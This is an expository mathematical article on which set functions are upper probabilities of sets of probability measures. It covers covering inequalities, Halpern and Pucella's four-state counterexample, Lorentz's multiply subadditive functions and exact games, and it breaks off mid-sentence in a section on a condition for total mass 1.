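# Which set functions are upper probabilities: axioms for envelopes of sets of probability measures

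## Upper probabilities and the question of what characterises them

An upper probability is a function that gives each event the largest probability it has under any measure in some set of probability measures. The corresponding lower probability gives each event the smallest. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use the pair when the evidence does not single out one probability measure, and their shared field is called imprecise probability.

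Any set of measures yields an upper probability by direct calculation. It is harder to tell whether a given assignment of one number to each event is the upper probability of some set of measures. Several properties common to all upper probabilities are easy to find, but it is harder to list properties that only upper probabilities satisfy.

### A bag of 100 marbles

Halpern and Pucella's *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* starts with the example of a bag of 100 marbles. Thirty are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A marble drawn at random is red with probability 0.3 and blue or yellow with probability 0.7, but the description of the bag doesn't determine the probability of blue alone.

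Halpern and Pucella use one measure for each possible proportion of blue marbles. The measure (0.3, α, 0.7 − α) gives red 0.3, blue α and yellow 0.7 − α, where α runs from 0 to 0.7. Together these measures represent the uncertainty about the draw. A bag of 100 marbles allows only 71 proportions, but including the values in between doesn't change any event's highest or lowest probability, because the probability of each of the eight events is either constant or linear in α and so takes its extremes at α = 0 and α = 0.7.

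| Event | Probability under (0.3, α, 0.7 − α) | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no colour (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| blue | α | 0 | 0.7 |
| yellow | 0.7 − α | 0 | 0.7 |
| red or blue | 0.3 + α | 0.3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1 − α | 0.3 | 1 |
| blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| any colour (certain) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, interprets the gap between the last two columns as a measure of ignorance. The draw of a red marble is uncertain, but the gap for red is 0 because the bag's contents determine its probability. The gap for blue is 0.7.

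A critic might prefer a single measure that treats blue and yellow alike and gives each 0.35. Halpern replies that people offered a choice between a dollar if the marble is red and a dollar if it is blue choose red, although this measure makes blue more likely. Most people also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If a bettor goes by a single measure μ, the first preference requires μ(red) > μ(blue) and the second requires μ(blue) > μ(red), so no measure fits both. The example descends from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), in which Ellsberg argued that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices.

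How common the pattern is is disputed. Halpern writes that people "invariably" prefer the red bet, whereas Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), cites experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern is less common than researchers had assumed. The case for a set of measures does not depend on how common the pattern is, because the description of the bag does not supply the number 0.35.

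### Definitions and the duality of upper and lower

Let Ω be the set of possible states, here the three colours, and let events be subsets of Ω. An *algebra of events* is a non-empty collection of events that contains Aᶜ (the states outside A) and A ∪ B whenever it contains A and B. It then also contains A ∩ B, which is the complement of Aᶜ ∪ Bᶜ. The eight events in the table form an algebra. So do the four events ∅, {red}, {blue, yellow} and Ω, and all the measures for the bag agree on this smaller algebra.

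A *probability measure* on an algebra is a non-negative function μ with μ(Ω) = 1 that is finitely additive, meaning that μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) whenever A and B are disjoint. It follows that μ(∅) = 0. On a finite algebra, finite additivity implies countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of disjoint events.

A *credal set* is a set of probability measures on the same algebra that represents someone's uncertainty. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term. Many writers also want the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members. The marble set is convex. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) describes convexity as usual but not obligatory. The definitions below don't require convexity, but they do require the set to be non-empty.

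For a credal set M, the *upper probability* U and the *lower probability* L are

U(A) = sup{μ(A) : μ in M} and L(A) = inf{μ(A) : μ in M}.

The supremum (sup) of a collection of numbers is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and the infimum (inf) is the largest number that no member falls below. The supremum is needed because a collection may have no maximum. Halpern gives the example of the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, ..., which has supremum 1 although no term equals 1. Similarly, if α ranged only over numbers strictly below 0.7, blue would still have an upper probability of 0.7, even though no measure would assign it that value.

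Either function determines the other. For every μ in M, additivity gives μ(A) = 1 − μ(Aᶜ). Now let μ vary over M. The left side comes closest to its smallest value when μ(Aᶜ) comes closest to its largest, so

L(A) = inf{1 − μ(Aᶜ)} = 1 − sup{μ(Aᶜ)} = 1 − U(Aᶜ).

In the marble table, the lower probability of yellow is 0 because the upper probability of "red or blue" is 1. Because of this duality, a theory of upper probabilities is also a theory of lower ones.

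Upper probabilities need not be additive. Blue and yellow each have upper probability 0.7, but "blue or yellow" also has upper probability 0.7, not 1.4, because no single composition of the bag maximises the probability of both colours. Upper probabilities are, however, *subadditive*, meaning that U(A ∪ B) ≤ U(A) + U(B) whenever A and B are disjoint. To prove this, note that every μ in M satisfies μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) ≤ U(A) + U(B), and take the supremum over M on the left.

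Writers use the term "upper probability" differently. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, uses it for a narrower class of functions than the one defined here. Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke (2014), in *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures*, use it for any function from events to numbers between 0 and 1, and call the function *coherent* if it is the upper envelope of a set of measures.

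### From numbers back to measures

Suppose we have only the last column of the marble table, without the measures. More generally, let v be a function that assigns a real number v(A) to every event A in an algebra. The question is whether there is a non-empty set M of probability measures such that v(A) = sup{μ(A) : μ in M} for every event A. The same set M must work for all events, and each v(A) must be the exact supremum, not just a bound.

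The *core* of v is the set of all probability measures that are at most v on every event. If v is the upper probability of some set M, then the core contains M, so the suprema over the core are at least v. They are also at most v by definition, so v is the upper probability of its core too. Therefore v is an upper probability exactly when it is the upper probability of its core. This fails if the core is empty, or if the supremum of P(A) over the core is less than v(A) for some event A.

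The question matters in practice because bounds on probabilities are often given without a set of measures. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* advises that experts may find it easier to give a range for a probability, such as "less than 5%", than a precise figure. An expert who gives such ranges event by event has not described a set of measures, and Miranda counts the difficulty of eliciting such a set among the drawbacks of the approach. Bounds given separately may also be inconsistent. In Miranda's smallest example, there are two states, each with a lower probability of 0.6. By duality, each has an upper probability of 0.4, but no measure can put at most 0.4 on each of two states and still total 1.

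Other numbers are calculated by a rule. One popular rule starts from a number π(x) between 0 and 1 for each state x, with at least one state at 1, and sets v(A) to the largest π(x) among the states in A. The result is a *possibility measure*. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) uses possibility measures in statistical inference and recovers each one as the upper envelope of the measures below it. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) applies the rule to a classifier's possible labels for an input and proves that the result is the upper envelope of a non-empty core.

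On a finite space the proof is short. Let t be a state with π(t) = 1. Every event that contains t has v equal to 1, so the measure that puts all its mass on t lies in the core, and the core is not empty. To reach v(A) for an event A that does not contain t, take the state s in A with the largest π, and put mass π(s) on s and the rest on t. This measure stays within the bound on events that contain t, where v is 1, and on events that contain s but not t, where v is at least π(s). It therefore lies in the core and gives A the value v(A).

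The guarantee no longer holds if the rule changes slightly. Suppose two experts each supply a possibility measure, and an analyst who trusts both takes the smaller of their two values for each event. Miranda and colleagues work through a case with three states.

| Event | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
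| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each expert's column is an upper probability, but the last column is not. It gives {1, 2} the value 1, while a measure with at most 0.5 on state 1 and at most 0.3 on state 2 can give {1, 2} at most 0.8. The core contains only the measure (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The bound of 0.7 on {1, 3} forces at least 0.3 onto state 2, which is also the most that state 2 may have, and the bound of 0.5 on {2, 3} fixes state 1 at 0.5 in the same way. The entry for {3} is therefore also wrong, since it should be 0.2 and not 0.5. If there were only states 1 and 2 and the experts' numbers for them stayed the same, the combined values would be 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to less than 1, so the core would be empty.

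The question took some time to appear in this form. Suppes and Zanotti (1989), in *Conditions on Upper and Lower Probabilities to Imply Probabilities*, note that Bruno de Finetti discussed imprecise evaluations with several examples but assumed that some probability always lies between the upper and lower numbers. Their counterexample to a related assumption uses four disjoint events A₁, …, A₄. Each has lower probability 0, and each union of two has lower and upper probability 1/2. A measure that respects these numbers gives A₁ ∪ A₂, A₁ ∪ A₃ and A₂ ∪ A₃ probability 1/2 each. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2μ(A₁) = 1/2. Every such measure therefore gives A₁ probability 1/4, and none attains the lower probability of 0.

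### Sound and complete lists of axioms

Checking the core event by event shows whether one particular table of numbers is an upper probability. A general answer would list conditions on the numbers themselves, without reference to measures. For ordinary probability, Halpern gives two such conditions as axioms, μ(Ω) = 1 and additivity on disjoint events. A function from events to numbers between 0 and 1 is a probability measure exactly when it satisfies both.

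A list of axioms for upper probabilities is *sound* if every upper probability satisfies all of them, and *complete* if every function that satisfies all of them is an upper probability. Proving soundness usually takes a line or two of algebra with an arbitrary set of measures, like the derivation of subadditivity above. To prove completeness, one has to construct measures from the function's values alone.

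Every upper probability v satisfies four axioms: v(∅) = 0, v(Ω) = 1, a larger event never has a smaller value, and v is subadditive on disjoint events. These axioms are not sufficient. On three states, let v(∅) = 0 and v(Ω) = 1, and let v be 0.5 on each single state, 0.6 on {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and 0.7 on {1, 3}. All four axioms hold. But a probability measure below v would put at least 0.4 on state 3, because {1, 2} gets at most 0.6, and for similar reasons at least 0.4 on state 1 and at least 0.3 on state 2. These bounds sum to 1.1, so the core of v is empty and v is not an upper probability.

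The problem comes from the three pairs taken together, which subadditivity on disjoint events does not compare. Covers make this comparison possible. A list of events *covers A n times* if every state in A lies in at least n events on the list, counting repeats separately. For example, the list {1, 2}, {1, 2} covers {1, 2} twice. Halpern and Pucella's example is the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, which covers {1, 2, 3} twice because state 1 lies in the first and last events, state 2 in the first two, and state 3 in the last two.

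A cover constrains an upper probability because measures are additive. For any μ, the sum μ({1, 2}) + μ({2, 3}) + μ({1, 3}) counts the probability of each state twice and therefore equals 2. No term exceeds the corresponding upper probability, so the three upper probabilities must total at least 2. In the marble bag, the three pairs of colours have upper probabilities 1, 0.7 and 1, totalling 2.7. In the table with the empty core, they total only 1.9. Anger and Lembcke proved in 1985 that a set function v is an upper probability exactly when v(∅) = 0, v(Ω) = 1 and v satisfies all inequalities of this kind, extended to allow extra coverage of one chosen event.

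## A four-state function that passes the simple inequalities and is not an upper probability

Inequalities about repeated covers are unfamiliar, and a better-known formula might seem able to replace them. Every probability measure μ satisfies the *inclusion-exclusion principle*, which for two events reads

μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A ∩ B).

For three events, the inclusion-exclusion principle adds the three separate probabilities, subtracts those of the three pairwise intersections and adds back the probability of A ∩ B ∩ C. Replacing "equals" with "at least", for any number of events, gives inequalities that characterise *belief functions*, from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. Every belief function is a lower probability, but not the reverse, so Halpern and Pucella consider whether similar inequalities could characterise all lower probabilities and, by duality, all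 upper ones.

### Five properties that follow from a sixth

They list five such inequalities, some of them from Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. With U for the upper and L for the lower probability of a credal set M, they are:

(1) U(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≤ ΣU(Aᵢ) − ΣL(Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ) + ΣU(Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ ∩ Aₕ) − …

(2) L(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≥ ΣL(Aᵢ) − ΣU(Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ) + ΣL(Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ ∩ Aₕ) − …

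(3) L(A ∪ B) + L(A ∩ B) ≤ L(A) + U(B) ≤ U(A ∪ B) + U(A ∩ B)

(4) L(A) + L(B) ≤ L(A ∪ B) + U(A ∩ B) ≤ U(A) + U(B)

(5) L(A) + L(B) ≤ L(A ∩ B) + U(A ∪ B) ≤ U(A) + U(B)

The sums in (1) and (2) run over single events, then pairs, then triples, and so on.

The mixture of upper and lower values makes these properties sound. For (1), take any μ in M and write out inclusion-exclusion for it. Replacing each added term by its upper probability and each subtracted term by its lower probability can only increase the right side, and the supremum over μ then gives (1). For the right-hand inequality in (5), every μ in M satisfies

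L(A ∩ B) + μ(A ∪ B) ≤ μ(A ∩ B) + μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) ≤ U(A) + U(B),

and again the supremum over μ finishes the argument. The same inequality with U in all four places is false for some upper probabilities, among them the one in the table below.

Halpern and Pucella prove that all five properties follow from a sixth, which also appears in Walley's book:

(6) If A ∩ B = ∅, then U(A) + L(B) ≤ U(A ∪ B) ≤ U(A) + U(B).

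To test a function v that comes without any measures, define its lower counterpart by duality, L(A) = 1 − v(Aᶜ). The right-hand inequality in (6) is then subadditivity on disjoint events. The left-hand inequality becomes v(A) + 1 ≤ v(A ∪ B) + v(Bᶜ). Put C = A ∪ B and D = Bᶜ. These two events have union Ω and intersection A, so the inequality reads

v(C) + v(D) ≥ 1 + v(C ∩ D) whenever C ∪ D = Ω.

Every pair C, D with union Ω arises in this way, from A = C ∩ D and B = Dᶜ, so the new form is just as general. This *covering-pair inequality* and subadditivity on disjoint events together make up the *simple inequalities*. Both belong to the family in Anger and Lembcke's theorem, with lists of only two events. For subadditivity, the disjoint events A and B cover A ∪ B once. For the covering-pair inequality, C and D cover Ω once and C ∩ D twice.

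The derivation of (5) from (6) shows how much the simple inequalities can do. Let R be the part of B that lies outside A. The events A and R are disjoint and have union A ∪ B, so

U(A ∪ B) ≤ U(A) + U(R).

The events R and A ∩ B are disjoint and have union B, so the left-hand inequality in (6) gives

U(R) + L(A ∩ B) ≤ U(B).

Adding these two lines and cancelling U(R) gives U(A ∪ B) + L(A ∩ B) ≤ U(A) + U(B), which is the right-hand inequality in (5) and also the two-event case of (1). Applying this inequality to Aᶜ and Bᶜ and using duality gives the left-hand inequality in (5).

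Longer unions need only repetition. For three events, treat A ∪ B as a single event to get

U(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≤ U(A ∪ B) + U(C) − L((A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C)).

The two-event case bounds U(A ∪ B), and (4) implies that the last term subtracts at least L(A ∩ C) + L(B ∩ C) − U(A ∩ B ∩ C). This gives (1) for three events, and induction extends it to n. None of these steps uses a measure, so a function that satisfies (6) also satisfies (1) to (5), whether or not it is an upper probability.

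### The envelope of four measures

Halpern and Pucella use four measures on the states a, b, c and d to show that (6) is not sufficient. The first four rows of the table define the measures, and additivity gives the rest.

| Event | μ₁ | μ₂ | μ₃ | μ₄ | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| {b} | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| {c} | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
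| {d} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a, b} | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| {a, c} | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {b, c} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| {a, d} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| {b, d} | 1/2 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| {c, d} | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| {a, b, c} | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| {a, b, d} | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |
| {a, c, d} | 3/4 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 1 | 1 |
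| {b, c, d} | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 1 |

The impossible event has upper probability 0 and the certain event 1. The measures μ₂, μ₃ and μ₄ put 1/2 on d and divide the other half among a, b and c in the proportions 0, 1 and 3, rotated from one measure to the next. This makes a, b and c interchangeable in the last column. Without the uniform measure μ₁, {a, b, c} would have upper probability 1/2 and every other entry in that column would stay the same.

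### Raising one entry

Let w agree with the last column except that w({a, b, c}) = 3/4 + ε, where 0 < ε < 1/8. Halpern and Pucella call the check that w satisfies (6) mechanical. It is also short, because only inequalities that involve {a, b, c} can change.

Subadditivity still holds after the increase. When {a, b, c} is one of the two disjoint events, the increase makes the inequality easier to satisfy. When {a, b, c} is the union, its two non-empty parts are a singleton and a pair, with values 3/8 and 1/2. These total 7/8, which is greater than 3/4 + ε.

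In the covering-pair inequality, the increase again raises the left side if {a, b, c} is C or D. It raises the right side only if {a, b, c} = C ∩ D. Since C ∪ D = Ω, one of the two events must then be {a, b, c} and the other Ω, so both sides equal 1 + w({a, b, c}) and the inequality holds. So w satisfies both simple inequalities and, with them, all of (1) to (5). This remains true at ε = 1/8, but subadditivity fails for larger ε.

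Now suppose that w is the upper probability of some set of measures. Since w({a, b, c}) exceeds 3/4, the definition of a supremum provides a measure μ in the set with μ({a, b, c}) > 3/4. This μ is at most w on every event, so it gives {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} at most 1/2 each. Their probabilities total at most 3/2. But each of a, b and c lies in exactly two of the three pairs, so

μ({a, b}) + μ({b, c}) + μ({a, c}) = 2μ({a, b, c}) > 3/2.

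This is a contradiction, so no set of measures has w as its upper probability. In terms of covers, the three pairs cover {a, b, c} twice, so the covering condition requires 2w({a, b, c}) ≤ 3/2, but 2w({a, b, c}) = 3/2 + 2ε.

The value of {a, b, c} can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4 while the other entries stay fixed. Monotonicity requires at least 1/2, the value of {a, b}, and the three pairs allow at most 3/4. Replacing μ₁ by a weighted average of μ₁ and μ₂ gives every value in this range, falling from 3/4 to 1/2 as the weight on μ₂ grows, while μ₂, μ₃ and μ₄ keep the other entries in place. The simple inequalities allow everything from 1/2 to 7/8, but values above 3/4 do not give an upper probability.

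### What conditions on two events miss

It may seem odd that (1) does not catch the error, since it applies to any number of events, including these three pairs. Their union is {a, b, c}, and their pairwise intersections are {a}, {b} and {c}, each with lower probability 0. Property (1) therefore gives

U({a, b, c}) ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3/2,

which is no restriction at all. Inclusion-exclusion counts the union once and tries to subtract the overlaps, but a sound inequality can subtract only their lower probabilities, and here there is nothing to subtract. The cover keeps the overlaps and uses them as a second copy of {a, b, c}, so the same total of 3/2 bounds twice the value instead of once.

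The function w also satisfies every covering inequality with a list of two events. It is monotone because, by (6), w(A ∪ B) is at least w(A) + L(B) for disjoint A and B, and L(B) is non-negative since w never exceeds 1. If the two events cover the target once, the inequality follows from subadditivity and monotonicity. If both contain the target, it follows from monotonicity alone. If they cover Ω, it follows from the covering-pair inequality, together with monotonicity when the target is smaller than the intersection. Showing that w is not an upper probability therefore takes a list of at least three events, and the three pairs work because they cover their target twice.

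The function w fails less severely than the last example in the previous section, where no measure lay below the given numbers. All four measures in the table lie below the envelope and therefore below w. The core of w is the same as the core of the envelope, because the bounds on the three pairs already force every measure below w to give {a, b, c} at most 3/4. The function w fails because no measure in the core gives {a, b, c} the value 3/4 + ε. Lowering that value to 3/4 and keeping the other fifteen would make w an upper probability.

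Huber, in a 1981 book, and Walley give other examples to show that properties of this type are insufficient.

### Why three states are not enough

Both faulty three-state functions in the previous section violate a simple inequality. The function with the empty core gives {1, 2} and {2, 3} the value 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2, but the covering-pair inequality requires at least 1 + 0.5. The combined possibility measures give {1, 2} the value 1, but the values of {1} and {2} total only 0.8. More generally, on three states, a function v with values between 0 and 1, v(∅) = 0 and v(Ω) = 1 is an upper probability whenever it satisfies the simple inequalities.

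To prove it, name the states x, y and z in any order and build a measure P by giving as much as possible to x, then to x and y together:

P(x) = v({x}), P(y) = v({x, y}) − v({x}), P(z) = 1 − v({x, y}).

These numbers sum to 1 and are non-negative because v is monotone, by the argument just given for w. We still need to compare P with v on the other events.

- P({y}) ≤ v({y}), because v({x, y}) ≤ v({x}) + v({y}).
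- P({z}) ≤ v({z}), because 1 ≤ v({x, y}) + v({z}).
- P({y, z}) ≤ v({y, z}), because 1 ≤ v({x}) + v({y, z}).
- P({x, z}) ≤ v({x, z}), because {x, y} and {x, z} have union Ω and intersection {x}, so that v({x, y}) + v({x, z}) ≥ 1 + v({x}).

So P lies in the core and equals v on {x} and on {x, y}. Any event with one or two states has one of these forms if we label the states suitably, so for each event, some measure in the core attains the value of v. When there are only two states, the measure that gives x the value v({x}) and y the rest works for the same reason.

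The construction fails on four states, even for the genuine envelope in the table. It assigns probabilities 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 to a, b, c and d, so {a, c} gets 5/8, which exceeds its bound of 1/2. The events {a, b} and {a, c} overlap and both leave out d, so neither subadditivity on disjoint events nor the covering-pair inequality applies to them. With only three states, two different pairs of states always overlap and have union Ω, so the covering-pair inequality applies.

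Results in cooperative game theory agree with this count. A *coalitional game* assigns a number to each group of players, and it is *exact* if, for every group, some way of dividing the total gives that group exactly its number and no group less than its own. Studený and Kratochvíl explain in *Combinatorial description of facets of the cone of exact games* (2025) that a non-negative exact game with total 1 is the lower probability of a credal set, with states in the role of players. Kroupa and Studený note in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games* (2018) that for three players the exact games are the *supermodular* ones, those with m(A ∪ B) + m(A ∩ B) ≥ m(A) + m(B) for all A and B. By duality, m satisfies this condition exactly when the upper function v satisfies v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all A and B. If neither of two subsets of a three-state space contains the other,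 they are disjoint or their union is Ω, so the condition on v reduces to the two simple inequalities.

A four-player game is exact if and only if it satisfies 44 inequalities listed by Kroupa and Studený. In terms of upper probabilities, 36 of them are simple inequalities, and each of the other eight involves three pairs of states. Four of these eight have the form 2v({a, b, c}) ≤ v({a, b}) + v({a, c}) + v({b, c}), and four have the form 1 + 2v({d}) ≤ v({a, d}) + v({b, d}) + v({c, d}). The function w violates exactly one of the 44.

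## Functions that depend only on the size of an event

The unit interval has infinitely many events, but the covering inequalities are still manageable there if v(A) depends only on the length of A. Then v(A) = F(length of A) for some function F on [0, 1], and each condition on v becomes a condition on the graph of F. In 1952, G. G. Lorentz worked out one such condition as a test case for a general theorem about suprema of additive functions. His condition is necessary but not sufficient for v to be an upper probability.

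### Lorentz's theorem

The question came from analysis. In *On the Theory of Spaces Λ*, Lorentz (1951) measured the size of a function f on an interval by the supremum of ∫φ|f| over a class of non-negative weight functions φ. One way to choose the class is to fix a set function Φ and admit every φ whose integral over each event e is at most Φ(e). This class is the core of Φ, except that the total integral of φ need not be 1. Lorentz wanted to know which Φ have Φ(e) equal to the supremum of these integrals for every e, and published the answer a year later.

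The answer applies to any *Boolean ring*, a collection of events that contains A ∪ B and A ∩ Bᶜ whenever it contains A and B. An algebra of events is a Boolean ring that has a largest event Ω, but a ring need not have one. A list e₁, …, eₘ *covers e exactly p times* if every state in e lies in exactly p of the listed events and no state outside e lies in any of them. A function v is *multiply subadditive* if

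p·v(e) ≤ v(e₁) + … + v(eₘ)

whenever the list covers e exactly p times. Lorentz (1952), in *Multiply Subadditive Functions*, proved that v is the supremum of a family of non-negative additive functions exactly when v is multiply subadditive and increasing, meaning that a larger event never has a smaller value. For an increasing v the inequality also holds when the list covers e at least p times, because trimming the events until the cover is exact can only lower the right side. The function w is increasing but fails this test at its three pairs, with p = 2.

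One half of the proof repeats the argument used for the three pairs. Every additive φ satisfies the inequality with equality, so a supremum of such functions satisfies the inequality.

For the other half, Lorentz turns events into vectors. Formal sums such as 2e₁ − e₂ + ½e₃ count as equal if splitting events into disjoint parts and collecting terms turns one into the other. Then p·e equals e₁ + … + eₘ exactly when the list covers e exactly p times. For each vector x, let P(x) be the infimum of |a₁|v(e₁) + … + |aₘ|v(eₘ) over all ways of writing x as a₁e₁ + … + aₘeₘ. For an event e, P(e) is at most v(e) by definition, and it is no smaller because v is increasing and multiply subadditive, so P(e) = v(e). By the Hahn-Banach theorem, a standard result on extending linear functions, each event e₀ has a linear function that is at most P everywhere and equal to P at e₀. Restricted to events, it is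 an additive φ with φ ≤ v and φ(e₀) = v(e₀). This φ may be negative on some events, so Lorentz replaces φ(e) by the supremum of φ over the events inside e. The new function is additive and non-negative, and it is still at most v because v is increasing.

A companion paper, *The Supremum of a Family of Additive Functions* (Halperin, 1952), extended the result to systems in which only some pairs of elements have a sum. Halperin replaced Lorentz's vector space with a semigroup, which has addition but not necessarily subtraction, and first had to prove a version of the Hahn-Banach theorem for semigroups.

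Computer scientists study the same class on finite sets under other names. *Tight Approximation for Unconstrained XOS Maximization* (2018) defines a *fractionally subadditive* function by allowing fractional weights on the events in a cover, as long as the weights of the events containing each element of the target add up to at least 1. Lorentz had already shown that the condition with real weights is no stronger than the condition with whole-number covers. An *XOS* function is a maximum of finitely many additive functions, and *Fractionally Subadditive Maximization under an Incremental Knapsack Constraint* (2021) credits Uriel Feige with proving that the two classes are the same.

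### Lorentz's condition on F

Now let the events be the subsets of the unit interval that have a length in the sense of Lebesgue measure. Let F be increasing with F(0) = 0, and set v(A) = F(length of A). Lorentz proved that v is multiply subadditive exactly when

F(kδ) ≥ k·F(δ) for 0 < k < 1 and 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

Equivalently, F(u)/u never increases as u grows. We call this the *origin condition* because F(u)/u is the slope of the line from the origin to (u, F(u)).

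Suppose first that the origin condition holds, and let e₁, …, eₘ cover an event e of length δ > 0 exactly p times. Each eᵢ lies inside e, so its length δᵢ is at most δ, and the lengths add up to pδ. The condition gives F(δᵢ) ≥ (δᵢ/δ)F(δ). Summing over i gives F(δ₁) + … + F(δₘ) ≥ p·F(δ), which is multiple subadditivity.

For the converse, suppose that v is multiply subadditive, let e have length δ, and let k = p/n be a fraction below 1. Cut e into n disjoint pieces of length δ/n and arrange them in a circle. For each piece, take the union of that piece and the next p − 1 pieces. Each of these n events has length kδ, and every piece lies in exactly p of them, so p·F(δ) ≤ n·F(kδ). Dividing by n gives the condition F(kδ) ≥ kF(δ). If k is irrational, apply this result to fractions k′ that approach k from below. Since F is increasing, F(kδ) ≥ F(k′δ) ≥ k′F(δ), and the right side tends to kF(δ).

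An example from Lorentz's paper shows that ordinary subadditivity is weaker than the origin condition. Let F rise from 0 to 1/2 with slope 3/2 on [0, 1/3], stay at 1/2 until 2/3, and then rise to 1 with slope 3/2. To check that v is subadditive, take two disjoint events of lengths s ≤ t. If s ≥ 1/3, their values total at least 1. If s < 1/3, then F(s) = 3s/2, and F grows by at most 3s/2 between t and t + s because its slope never exceeds 3/2. But the origin condition fails, since F(u)/u rises from 3/4 at u = 2/3 to 1 at u = 1.

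If the interval is cut into thirds, the three events that each omit one third form a cyclic cover. They cover the interval twice and have value 1/2 each, so every non-negative additive function below v has a total of at most 3/4. The function that assigns each event 3/4 of its length reaches this bound, which is less than v(Ω) = 1.

In *Pricing Multi-Unit Markets*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2017) apply the discrete version of the test to buyers whose value for a bundle of identical items depends only on the number of items. Such a valuation is XOS exactly when v(i) ≥ (i/j)·v(j) for i < j. They also show that if a valuation fails this test, replacing v(i) by the largest value of (i/j)·v(j) over all j ≥ i gives the smallest XOS valuation that is nowhere below v. Applying the same formula to Lorentz's example changes F only between 1/2 and 1, where it becomes F(u) = u.

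### Envelopes of measures with different totals

Lorentz's theorem does not fix the totals of the additive functions. A ring without a largest event has no Ω whose value could be set to 1, and even on an algebra, v(Ω) = 1 ensures only that the totals are at most 1 and come arbitrarily close to it. This doesn't matter to a buyer, but an upper probability requires every measure to have total 1.

To see the difference, let F(u) = 1.5u up to u = 1/2, F(u) = 3/4 from there to u = 3/4, and F(u) = u from 3/4 to 1. The ratio F(u)/u is 1.5 at first, falls to 1 at u = 3/4 and then stays at 1. The origin condition therefore holds, and v is a supremum of non-negative additive functions. But two events of length 3/4 can together cover the interval and overlap in an event of length 1/2. For an upper probability, the covering-pair inequality would require

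1 + 3/4 ≤ 3/4 + 3/4,

which is false.

Let A have length 1/2, and let φ be a non-negative additive function with φ ≤ v and φ(A) = v(A) = 3/4. If B is an event of length 1/4 outside A, then A ∪ B has length 3/4 and φ(A ∪ B) ≤ 3/4, so φ(B) = 0. The complement of A is the union of two such events, so φ assigns only 3/4 to the whole space. One such φ assigns each event 1.5 times the length of its intersection with A.

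Length is the only probability measure that lies below v. To prove this, let μ be a probability measure in the core. It gives every event of length 3/4 at most 3/4 and so, taking complements, gives every event of length 1/4 at least 1/4. Four disjoint events of length 1/4 fill the interval, so each has probability exactly 1/4. Now take two disjoint events of equal length a < 1/4, and add to each the same event of length 1/4 − a, disjoint from both. Both unions have probability 1/4, so the two events have equal probability. Therefore, if we cut the interval into n > 4 pieces of equal length, each piece has probability 1/n. Every event of length m/n consists of m such pieces, so it has probability m/n, and approximation by rational lengths extends the result to all other events. The upper envelope of the core thus gives A the value 1/2 instead of 3/4.

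The same thing happens on finite spaces. Csóka, Herings and Kóczy (2007), in *Balancedness Conditions for Exact Games*, work with lower envelopes, so their inequalities are reversed. A game is *totally balanced* if, for every group of players, the group's value can be divided among its members so that no smaller group within it gets less than its own value. Assigning large amounts to everyone else extends this division to an additive function that lies above the game and equals it at that group, but its total may be too large. They prove that a game is exact, which for non-negative games with total 1 means being a lower probability, if and only if it is totally balanced and satisfies a further family of inequalities, which they call *overbalancedness*.

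Their four-player example shows why the further inequalities matter. With its numbers halved, the full group has value 1, every pair or triple that contains player 1 has value 1/2, and all other groups have value 0. Suppose an additive function μ with total 1 lies above the game. Adding the requirements for the three pairs that contain player 1 gives 2μ({1}) + 1 ≥ 3/2, so player 1 receives at least 1/4, and no such μ gives player 1 the game's value of 0. The corresponding upper function, like w, satisfies both simple inequalities.

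### The condition that total mass 1 adds

The two overlapping events of length 3/4 belong to a larger family of covers, which yields a second condition on F: the ratio

(1 − F(u))/(1 − u)

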